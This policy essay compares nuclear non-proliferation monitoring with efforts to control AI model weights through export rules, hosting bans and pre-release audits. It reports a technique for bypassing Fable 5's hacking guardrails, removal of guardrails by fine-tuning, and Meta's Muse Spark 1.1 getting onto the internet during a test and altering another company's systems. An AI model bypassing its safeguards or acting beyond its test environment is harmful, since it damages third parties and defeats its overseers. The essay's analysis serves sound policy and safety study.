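Here p is the chance that a state attempts to build a bomb in a given year, d is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt in time, r is the chance that an effective response follows, and L is the loss the response averts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the spread of the capability makes attempts five times as likely and timely detection half as likely.

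| | Before diffusion | After diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt (p) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance of timely detection (d) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of an effective response (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yearly benefit of monitoring | 0.008L | 0.02L |
| Expected loss that remains | 0.012L | 0.08L |

The benefit rises by a factor of two and a half. Monitoring now prevents only a fifth of the expected loss instead of two-fifths, but the expected loss is much larger. The sceptic is right that detection has got worse and the world has become more dangerous, but giving up monitoring would do more harm than before. As long as attempts remain possible, the benefit reaches zero only if d or r does. This would happen if the breakout time failed the timing test, because even the best inspectors could not then detect an attempt in time.

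The result depends on p rising. Many states that could build a bomb have never wanted one, so the spread of know-how may make attempts only slightly more likely. If p stayed at 0.02 while d fell to 0.4, the benefit of monitoring would halve to 0.004L, and p would have to double to restore it.

The model also leaves out cost, the subject of the more modest version of the argument from diffusion. Cost grows with the number of countries and plants to inspect, and Roberts notes that the IAEA lacks the resources to meet its timing goals at hundreds of low-risk sites. Monitoring would not be worth paying for if it cost more than 0.02L a year.

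Deterrence, by contrast, raises the benefit of monitoring. The formula treats p as fixed, but if inspections persuaded one in five would-be violators not to try, p would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. The expected loss would then be 0.10L without monitoring and 0.064L with it, a benefit of 0.036L, which is nearly double the earlier figure. The model also omits the value of reassurance and the harm from false alarms, which could be severe if one led to an air raid. Strictly, d should include only the attempts that intelligence services would have missed without monitoring.

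### Plants that nobody declared

A state that wants a bomb has good reason to avoid the plants that inspectors visit. For a long time the IAEA could do little about this. In 1985 it acknowledged that its statute did not allow it to search for secret nuclear activity, and that it had no specific procedures for checking whether a state had declared all its material. After the Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret programme, Fetter called the inability to detect undeclared plants the most important factor in the failure. He added that inspections at declared sites had worked well, which was why cheats would build elsewhere.

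The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, which a state signs in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must declare more of its nuclear work to the agency, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors may visit more places at short notice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 134 states with a protocol in force in 2019, besides Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Signing is voluntary, so the states of greatest concern can stay out. Iran agreed to apply its protocol provisionally under the 2015 deal, but by 2019 its parliament had not brought it formally into force.

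Inspectors with wider rights still have to know where to look. Kemp and his co-authors doubted that emissions would reveal a small centrifuge plant, and Fetter agreed that enrichment is much harder to detect from a distance than separating plutonium. The protocol mentions a possible remedy, sampling air, water and soil across a whole region. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a study in the late 1990s found this far too expensive, and eleven years later the IAEA judged that the cost would have to fall tenfold.

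Fetter was more hopeful about detecting the outside supplies a secret plant needs. Producing enough uranium for five bombs a year requires mining and refining 25 to 50 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore, and he thought inspectors could detect an operation of that size. Kemp's small plant, which makes material for one bomb a year, would need only 5 to 10 tons, so it would be harder to detect this way. Fetter also expected a weapons programme to involve several hundred scientists and technicians, any of whom might talk, though he thought informers were far less dependable in authoritarian states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has tried to find suspicious trade in public shipping and company records, with promising early results, but a programme that buys little abroad would leave few such records.

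The Additional Protocol makes inspectors more likely to find a secret plant, but the chance is still not high. How much this matters depends on how long breakout takes. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could take up to 24 days to admit inspectors to a suspect site. That delay does little harm when breakout takes a year, but a two-week breakout could be finished before inspectors arrive.

### After detection

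Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, thought the experts of his day worried too much about how to catch violators and too little about what would happen next. "Yet detecting violations is not enough," he wrote in *After Detection* (1961, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered included hostile world opinion and the injured country's political and military responses. The military response might only restore the position that country would have had without an agreement, or it might go further.

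The penalty for cheating matters more as detection gets harder. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses C if it is caught. It should expect to lose by cheating when d × C is greater than (1 − d) × G, where d is the chance of detection. If d is 0.8, a penalty just over a quarter of the gain is enough to deter. If d is 0.4, the penalty has to exceed one and a half times the gain, which is six times as much. If other countries impose no penalty, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

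The record partly supports Iklé's pessimism. In 2013 a worldwide network of sensors detected a North Korean nuclear test, and the organisation that runs the network published the location and depth within two hours, before Pyongyang had said anything. North Korea kept its weapons despite the quick detection. The IAEA cannot enforce its findings. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council and suspend its own assistance, but in 1983 it conceded that collective sanctions against Italy in the 1930s and Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s had not been very effective. Responses can also be slow. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) studied how violators and enforcers dealt with each other over four undisputed violations, and its account of one, an illegal Soviet radar, runs from 1983 to 1993.

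Defenders can reply that monitoring affects how governments respond to a violation as well as whether they detect it. Governments find it easier to act together when they agree on the facts. Fetter credited American satellite photographs with winning international support for the IAEA's efforts to uncover secret work in Iraq and North Korea. But Mayhew and colleagues argue that positions tend to harden once a dispute over cheating becomes public, so it is better to raise concerns early and in private. They draw this lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US-Soviet ban on a class of missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after the two sides failed to resolve their accusations of cheating.

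Iklé's objection also applies mainly to warning and deterrence. If r is zero, the benefit in the model disappears, but a state that keeps its promises can still use inspections to show its neighbours that they don't need to arm.

### Lengthening the road back

Disarmament scholars assume that know-how is permanent and aim to make rebuilding slow, expensive and easy to notice. Muti and colleagues apply their scale of irreversibility to a whole programme as well as to single steps. A state that keeps its highly enriched uranium under seal at home could quickly recover it. But if the state has also dismantled its centrifuges and removed its equipment for making uranium metal, it must rebuild several things, and each gives inspectors another chance to notice. Muti and colleagues would concentrate long-term monitoring on whatever the state could reverse most easily.

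Some of the know-how may also fade. In a 2010 paper quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, examined "weaponless deterrence", the idea that disarmed states could still deter each other by being ready to rebuild. He distinguished the general principles of a bomb, which will survive, from the harder-to-preserve knowledge of how to make a compact warhead that can fly on a missile and withstand re-entry. Some of the experts he interviewed doubted that people who had never built or tested such weapons could quickly and reliably reproduce current American designs.

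Ford saw the loss of weapons expertise as a problem for weaponless deterrence, while Foreign Policy In Focus took it as good news for disarmament, but it offers only limited hope. A state that would settle for a crude bomb does not need a modern warhead, and Fetter's estimate that a former nuclear power could rearm in as little as a month suggests that lost expertise would not cause a long delay, at least in the early years. Most of the delay would still have to come from controlling nuclear material. Letting expertise fade could also make disarmament harder to verify, because the laboratories that know how to build weapons develop many of the verification tools.

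Fetter also saw a dilemma in weaponless deterrence. If states may keep bomb components in monitored storage, they have less reason to hide weapons, since they could rearm if another state cheated. But the permitted work would make secret work easier to hide, and in a crisis each side might rush to rearm before the other. Making rearmament take longer avoids that race, provided that every state really starts from scratch.

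A former nuclear power could hide a dozen finished bombs in an ordinary warehouse with a few trusted people to look after them, and Fetter thought that no conceivable inspection system could rule this out. Such a state would not need to build new ones, so it would give no warning. He concluded that complete disarmament would be possible only when governments considered this kind of cheating unlikely or unimportant, and he expected verified reductions to help build the necessary trust.

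## The case against controlling AI models that are already public

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gets an exact copy of the model, whereas Khan's customers had to work out what was missing from their centrifuge plans. Each further copy of the weights requires only storage and bandwidth.

The developer cannot recall copies of a public model that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites may agree to delete their copies, which would deter some casual users, but people who already have the file can keep running it privately and remove the guardrails. The developer also cannot fix those private copies if researchers later find that the model is more dangerous than the tests suggested.

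The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and that after even one such leak it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading. The framework uses this to explain why closed models need protection, but the same facts count against trying to control a model after publication. A ban would bind the companies, universities and hobbyists who obey the law, while anyone planning an attack could keep the weights. Police would have to search private computers to enforce the ban.

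This is a good argument against controlling models that are already public. People often extend it to new models, reasoning that a new model no better than the public ones should also be left uncontrolled, or that restricting anything rivals will soon match is pointless. Those conclusions need further support, much of which comes from export law.

### What export law does about things people can already get

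The United States has long had to decide whether to restrict goods that foreigners can buy elsewhere. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states as policy that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad. Under the "foreign availability" test in the export regulations, officials ask whether buyers can actually get the item from a non-American source, whether it is of comparable quality, and whether there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. Even if all three are true, the president can keep the control on national security grounds.

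The question about quantity made sense for machine tools, since a foreign factory that makes ten a year cannot supply a country that needs thousands. One public weights file can supply everyone, so the test depends almost entirely on comparable quality. To apply it to a new American model, somebody would have to test both that model and the foreign one so officials could compare their performance.

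The regulations also generally exclude unclassified information and software that someone has "published", which means made available to the public without restrictions on how people pass it on. Posting a file on an open website counts. The exclusion does not depend on how dangerous the material is.

The US government fought over both ideas in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an American engineer, that he could export a textbook on cryptography without a licence but needed one for a disk containing source code printed in the same book. Prosecutors spent years investigating Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose encryption program had spread over the internet, before dropping the case in 1996.

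President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls later that year. He said in the order that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, so officials did not have to apply the foreign-availability test. The department loosened the controls a few years later, in January 2000. It allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength after a technical review, and allowed programmers to post source code if they notified the government.

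Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, cite this history as a warning in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that court rulings and executive action undid the restrictions, and that encryption later supported online banking and shopping. They also recall a 1995 bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime.

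Encryption supports the claim that governments struggle to restrict code that is already public, but it is a weaker guide to how much harm the code will do. Strong encryption protects whoever installs it, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending partly on who uses it first. Clinton's order also challenges the view that foreign availability alone makes controls pointless. A government can accept that specialists have a substitute and still want to slow the technology's spread into ordinary products, although delaying encryption also left many people with weaker security.

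### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated open models

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied these ideas to AI in January 2025, in the regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. It used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of capability, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau divided models as follows.

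| Model | Licence needed to export the weights? | The bureau's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations | No | Copies were already stored around the world, and foreign sources offered similar models |
| Closed, above the threshold, stronger than the best open-weight model | Yes, with exceptions for companies from the United States and eighteen listed partners | A single theft could have extreme consequences |
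| Closed, above the threshold, weaker than the best open-weight model | No | Nobody would bother to steal it |
| Open-weight | No | The benefits outweighed the risks "for now" |

The bureau wrote that controls on the smaller closed models "would be ineffective", but it applied this argument from diffusion only to models behind the frontier. It expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier, and it wanted time to understand and prepare for each generation before the weights spread. It did not restrict access through a developer's own service, so foreign customers could still use the best models.

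Their reasons for exempting open-weight models were more provisional and depended on the risks and benefits at the time. No open-weight model was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations, and the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. Publication also let independent researchers study the risks, and let small companies make products, such as translation tools, that the large developers lacked the expertise to build. The bureau did not rule out controlling open weights later. It said the government would keep watching the risks and consider what to do if they grew.

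Because weaker closed models were exempt, the licensing threshold could change when someone published a more capable model. A closed model needed a licence only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and also more than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, every closed model trained with less than that would no longer need a licence. The developer who published it could be in any country and did not have to consult the bureau.

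People could also keep training a published model without bringing it under the rule, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of C, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Exempting closed models weaker than the best public one is sensible if the only aim is to avoid pointless licences, since a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than one available free. Excluding published weights had an odder result. A company with a powerful closed model could need permission to send it to one customer in Brazil but not to post it for the whole world. The bureau could tolerate this while no open-weight model was near the threshold. If one had passed it, officials would have had to choose between keeping the exemption and restricting publication.

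They never had to choose, because in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." The rule nevertheless stayed legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress. GAO found that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

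Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new regulation formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and removed category 4E091, a control on model weights. The regulation instead puts new limits on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Nobody enforced the weights control, so we can learn little from its removal about whether such a rule could have delayed the spread of closed models.

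### An order against two closed models

The Commerce Department made a much more abrupt attempt at control in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

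The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's guardrails, which limit help with hacking. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said that other public models could find these flaws without a bypass, and that the level of capability shown was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)".

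The substitution argument applies here too. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, cutting off one supplier mainly hurts that supplier's legitimate customers. The argument is stronger when the substitute is an open-weight model, because the government could also write to the maker of another closed model, but no supplier can cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded.

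Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and its claim is fairly narrow. It compared other models with what the demonstration showed, but Fable 5 might be able to do much more if someone got past its guardrails completely. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some guardrails lifted, to fewer customers, presumably because it did not think every competitor's product was equivalent. Showing that the order was pointless would require comparing the full capabilities of the restricted models with those of the substitutes.

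Because both models were closed, Anthropic could shut off access for everyone. It was also already keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the guardrails. Anthropic objected to this order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

### Why denial gets harder with time

A restriction on an AI capability may work at first but not keep working. Helen Toner made this argument in response to Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building stronger guardrails. Toner agrees that terrorists may try to use AI for catastrophic attacks and that society is not ready. But she doubts that anyone can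 deny them a given capability indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

She asks the reader to imagine that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a small bomb. At first, governments could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

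The number of people who can reproduce a capability matters so much for AI because one leak can supply everyone else. Suppose each organisation holding a dangerous model independently has a 1% chance of leaking or publishing it in a given year. With N organisations, the chance that none does so that year is 0.99ᴺ.

| Organisations with the capability | Chance of a year without a leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
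| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The 1% figure is invented, and better security would lower the risk. But to keep the 90% chance with a thousand organisations, each would need a risk of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. The larger group would probably also include many organisations with less money for security.

Toner's conclusion applies to efforts to keep a fixed capability out of people's hands permanently, and she allows for more control than people who cite her against it sometimes suggest. Developers usually keep frontier models private, and open equivalents appear months or years later. She thinks this gap, the "adaptation buffer", is valuable and supports limited efforts to lengthen it. She also wants better forecasts, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people with biological weapons tasks. Forecasts effectively lengthen the buffer by letting defenders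 start work earlier, before the capability is widely available.

For biological threats, Toner suggests using the time before a capability spreads to screen orders for synthetic DNA, invest in vaccines and improve disease monitoring. If developers discover a capability 18 months before it becomes public, and power companies need a year to secure their systems, the companies have six months to spare. If developers discover it only nine months before, the companies will be three months late, even though the capability has spread no faster. This resembles Wohlstetter's test of whether a warning comes early enough, but here the response is to strengthen defences, and the spread itself may be unstoppable.

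Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. In the second case there might be no buffer, because attackers would already have the model files.

She also separates this argument from policies aimed at the frontier. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from running eight of them in a basement, but they may limit how many organisations can build the very large clusters needed for the most advanced models. She does not claim that adaptation will handle the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because society has much less experience with that problem than with the misuse of new tools.

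Some of the disagreement may be about wording. When Toner questions advocates of non-proliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, or to stop China from stealing American models, and that they expect AI to advance too fast for long-term controls to matter. Her own view is similar, but she thinks they weaken their case by presenting their goal as a permanent system for keeping AI from terrorists, which sounds intrusive and unworkable.

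### Resilience instead of a single barrier

Kapoor and Narayanan put even less weight on denying access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nuclear controls were costly but at least partly enforceable, because bombs depend on enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the most advanced models within months. A government serious about denying access would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable closed ones, probably by requiring a licence for each release. They fear it would then demand similar powers over the next technology.

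Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms spread across the early internet, the lasting answer was better software, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had the advantage of better access to the systems being tested.

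This defence works whether an attacker uses a downloaded model, a stolen one or no model at all. Restricting access to AI models gives no protection against someone who gets around the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that a single technical advance that made training cheaper could defeat such restrictions, and that the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on them.

The comparison with fuzzers has limits. Using a fuzzer well takes some skill, whereas a capable model might plan and carry out much of an attack for someone with none. A large software company can also adopt new tools much faster than a school or a small hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They say that attackers had the advantage for a period in the internet's early years, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real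 risk.

They also concede that the US government has been bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can order a company to withhold a model almost at once. They conclude that ordinary government should be improved, but a supporter of controls could argue for slowing the release of dangerous models until it is. They themselves accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they describe voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time. Like Toner, they object mainly to relying on denial for long.

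### Measuring what one release adds

A developer can also argue that the marginal risk of publishing a particular new model is small. If a model explains a dangerous procedure that anyone can find with a web search, for example, its explanation alone adds little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess marginal risk. An assessor should identify the threat, work out the risk and the defences that would exist without the open model, and only then look for evidence that the model adds risk. The assessor should also ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed had not done enough to establish the marginal risk.

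OpenAI used this approach in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Ordinary safety tests would have been of limited use because they measure a model with its guardrails in place. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead imitated a skilled, well-funded attacker by training versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then tested these versions for dangerous capabilities and compared the scores with those of other models.

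The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the altered gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download, including ones from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It might slightly raise what open models could do in biology, but the researchers judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

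The study's design is better than testing a model only with its guardrails in place, since attackers will remove them. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and its tests were a substitute for real attacks. Outsiders also have unlimited time to improve a published model and can use techniques developed after the study. The result applies to gpt-oss and its rivals in mid-2025, and the next release would need its own test. Accepting the study as a reason to publish therefore means accepting that the new model was worth examining first.

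### When small additions accumulate

The ratchet objection to comparing a model with other open-weight models is that each release becomes part of what attackers already have, which raises the baseline for the next. Developers could each show truthfully that their own model added little, even if together they added a great deal.

Suppose the risk from open-weight models starts at 100 on some scale, and developers may publish any model that raises the current risk by no more than 5%. If each release raises it by the full 5%, the risk reaches about 163 after ten releases and 265 after twenty, without anyone breaking the rule. If the rule instead capped the risk at 120, the fourth release would break it, because the risk would reach about 122.

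The developer of the twentieth model can fairly answer that if a rival is about to publish something equally capable, holding back may reduce the risk for only a few weeks. This argument is less convincing when several developers make it at once, each citing the others as the reason its own restraint would achieve nothing. The argument also assumes that the release does not affect rivals' progress, although other developers may learn from a published model or build on it. An estimate of the release's marginal risk should therefore include how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

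Comparing each model with a fixed level of danger avoids the ratchet, because the standard does not move when someone else publishes a model. OpenAI's "High" level in the gpt-oss study is such a standard, as long as the company does not change it. The comparison with existing open-weight models does not avoid the ratchet, and neither did the Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one. The drawback of a fixed standard is that once a foreign developer has published a model above the line, holding back an equivalent one denies legitimate users a choice of supplier while doing very little to hinder attackers.

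The ratchet objection applies to the decision about the twentieth model, when the developer can still keep the weights private. It provides no way to recall the first nineteen. If those models have already raised the risk to 253, withholding the twentieth will not lower it, and only better defences can.

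## The case for monitoring open models and new training

People who want AI monitored mostly accept that nobody can recall a published model. They argue that governments can still influence the developer's next release, the companies that host the model, and the data centres where later models train. Each needs different monitoring by different people.

| Object of control | What monitoring could still reveal or prevent | Who could do it |
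|---|---|---|
| A model already released | How far it has spread and which newer models derive from it. It cannot prevent private use. | Researchers, download sites, investigators |
| Its hosting and use | Who offers the model and who runs it on rented computers. Hosts can remove it or close accounts. | Download sites, cloud providers, regulators |
| The next release | What the model can do once someone removes its guardrails. The developer can still change, delay or withhold it. | Developers, outside testers, governments |
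| The next large training run | Who has enough computing power to train a stronger model, and when they use it. A government can require tests before the model is finished. | Cloud providers, chip sellers, regulators, possibly foreign inspectors |

Monitoring a released model mainly helps defenders understand what they are facing. Starting earlier in a model's life gives people more options for acting on what they find.

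### Following a released model

A user can download a published model's weights, fine-tune them (train them a little further on new examples) and post the result under another name. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. If researchers found a dangerous ability in one of the originals, a site that wanted to act on the finding would have to work out which of the derivatives it hosts had inherited that ability.

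The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, describes two ways to trace a model's origins in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. A developer can watermark a model by hiding a pattern in its weights that a test can later detect. Researchers can also study a model's "heritage" by looking for signs that it was developed from another model. The institute admits that people can defeat these methods with some effort, but compares them to fingerprints, which help detectives even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting download sites to build the tests into their systems.

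Outsiders cannot test weights that stay on a private computer. Comparing weights would also miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two would have no weights in common. Tracking is therefore most useful in the large public part of the market, where most users are law-abiding and would probably switch to a safer version if told about a problem. UK AISI suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one to speed up the switch, and adds that halting downloads can still slow the spread of the old model.

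### Hosts that the law can reach

The Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of new AI models in 2026, but it apparently left out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls this a mistake. He thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. He wants the government to test them by the same standard as closed ones and ban only those that fail.

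MacCarthy gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, it got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy doesn't think that version should be exempt from testing just because more people will be able to run it.

The usual objection is that only law-abiding companies would obey a ban. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun laws, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography without expecting perfect obedience. He also doubts that a banned model would be easy to get. Most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to download it, or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would drive the model underground, and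 ordinary businesses would not want to get it there.

His comparison with other crimes works better for some harms than for others. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model. Of these, 990 are unskilled and would each do one unit of harm, and ten are skilled and would each do 100, for a total of 1,990 units. A hosting ban that stops four-fifths of the unskilled group and none of the skilled would prevent 792 units, or about 40% of the harm. If each skilled user would instead do 1,000 units, the same ban would prevent only about 7%. Fraud and harassment probably resemble the first case, because the damage comes from many small incidents. An engineered epidemic resembles the second, because one success could do more harm than the ban prevents.

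A ban has even less effect if people have already downloaded private copies. An American developer whose model fails a test before publication still has the only copy, so a ban on releasing it could work very well. A Chinese developer can publish first, and then American officials can act only against the hosts. Anyone who downloaded the model before the ban could still run it on a rented computer. To enforce the ban, the cloud provider would have to find out what its customers were running, which many lawful customers would consider an intrusion.

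MacCarthy sees foreign hosts as the main gap in enforcement. He proposes that the United States cooperate with China on a few shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and notes that the two countries' police already work together against child pornography networks and online scams. He would also require any model sold in the United States to pass American safety tests, which would give Chinese companies a reason to cooperate. That requirement could influence developers that earn money from American customers, but it would have less effect on those that give their models away.

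A ban would also affect many ordinary businesses. The National Law Review reported that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. When American officials discussed liability for companies that host Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models, but replacing a model would also be costly for start-ups that have built products on it. MacCarthy's narrower ban avoids most of these costs as long as few models fail.

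He is less convincing when he says closed models have the same weakness because users can fine-tune away their guardrails too. Customers normally fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, where the developer can inspect the training examples and close the account. His main point still holds, though. If users can strip the guardrails from an open model, testers should examine it without them.

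### Where an export control can work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes a related argument about trade law. Khawam writes that a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The article opens with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality as requests came in.

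That episode is a useful test of what makes a control point "right". The order certainly stopped people from using the models, because all use went through one company. But for about three weeks, foreign and American customers alike lost a service that most of them had been using lawfully. A second letter two weeks after the first exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional guardrails, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, as The National Law Review recounts. A company that had already verified its customers could have complied with much less disruption, so how well a control point works depends partly on what its operator knows beforehand.

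A published model file has no such point of control. The developer would have to identify everyone who downloads it, and even then the first approved customer could pass it on. A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would therefore destroy the open access that makes them useful, without effectively reducing foreign risks or doing much about misuse at home. Another predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would send foreign governments, universities and start-ups to Chinese models.

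These objections are strong against one country restricting all its open releases, but weaker against chip controls. Toner points out that chip controls may limit who can train a frontier model but not who can run an existing one. By Khawam's standard, then, the right point of control for stopping a new training run could be useless against a model that is already public.

### What developers can do before release

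A developer that still holds the only copy of a model can change it, decide who uses it or keep it private. AISI's researchers consider filtering the training data and "full-access audits" especially important.

Filtering means removing text on dangerous subjects before training, so that the model learns little about them. Developers add most guardrails later, by training the model to withhold dangerous information it has already learned. UK AISI reports that users need only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes of work to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering. In a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting this kind of attack, with no significant loss of performance elsewhere.

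A defence ten times better than one that lasts minutes may still not last very long. At the scale of the web, a filter will also miss some dangerous pages and discard some useful ones. A user who already has the missing documents could give them to the model directly. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model can be a good general assistant without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but much of what it needs to find software flaws is ordinary programming skill.

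Full-access audits measure the risk that remains. Auditors get the model's weights, so they can try the kind of attack that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. UK AISI calls this a crucial step for open releases. An audit can't stop a release by itself, so someone has to decide beforehand which results would stop it. The audit also needs outside auditors with enough time and computing power. Otherwise, the public has to trust the developer's own testing.

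In staged access, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. Developers can also check customers' identities and limit the riskier functions to people they have vetted. How much developers learn depends on how long they wait. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, eleven days later. Meta disclosed Muse Spark 1.1's break-in on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to the public. If Meta had followed an eleven-day schedule, the weights would have been out before customers heard of the incident.

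Some other measures offer weaker protection. For example, a developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but many small companies will leave it on because they don't want their products to cause harm. Detailed documentation helps outside researchers study the model. Keeping a high-risk model's weights private is the surest measure, but it also denies them to the researchers and businesses that would have used them well.

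Technical work on managing the risks of open-weight models is at an early stage. Stephen Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, covering training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. A law could already require an audit before a model's release, but requiring tamper-proof guardrails would be premature because nobody knows how to build them.

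### China's draft export catalogue

China is the main supplier of widely used open-weight models, so its rules could affect future releases more than any of MacCarthy's proposals for American hosts. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies need a licence to export or may not export at all.

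The most important entry for open models covers the "core technology" of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives three thresholds. A company would need a licence if the model meets any one of them:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights;
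- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

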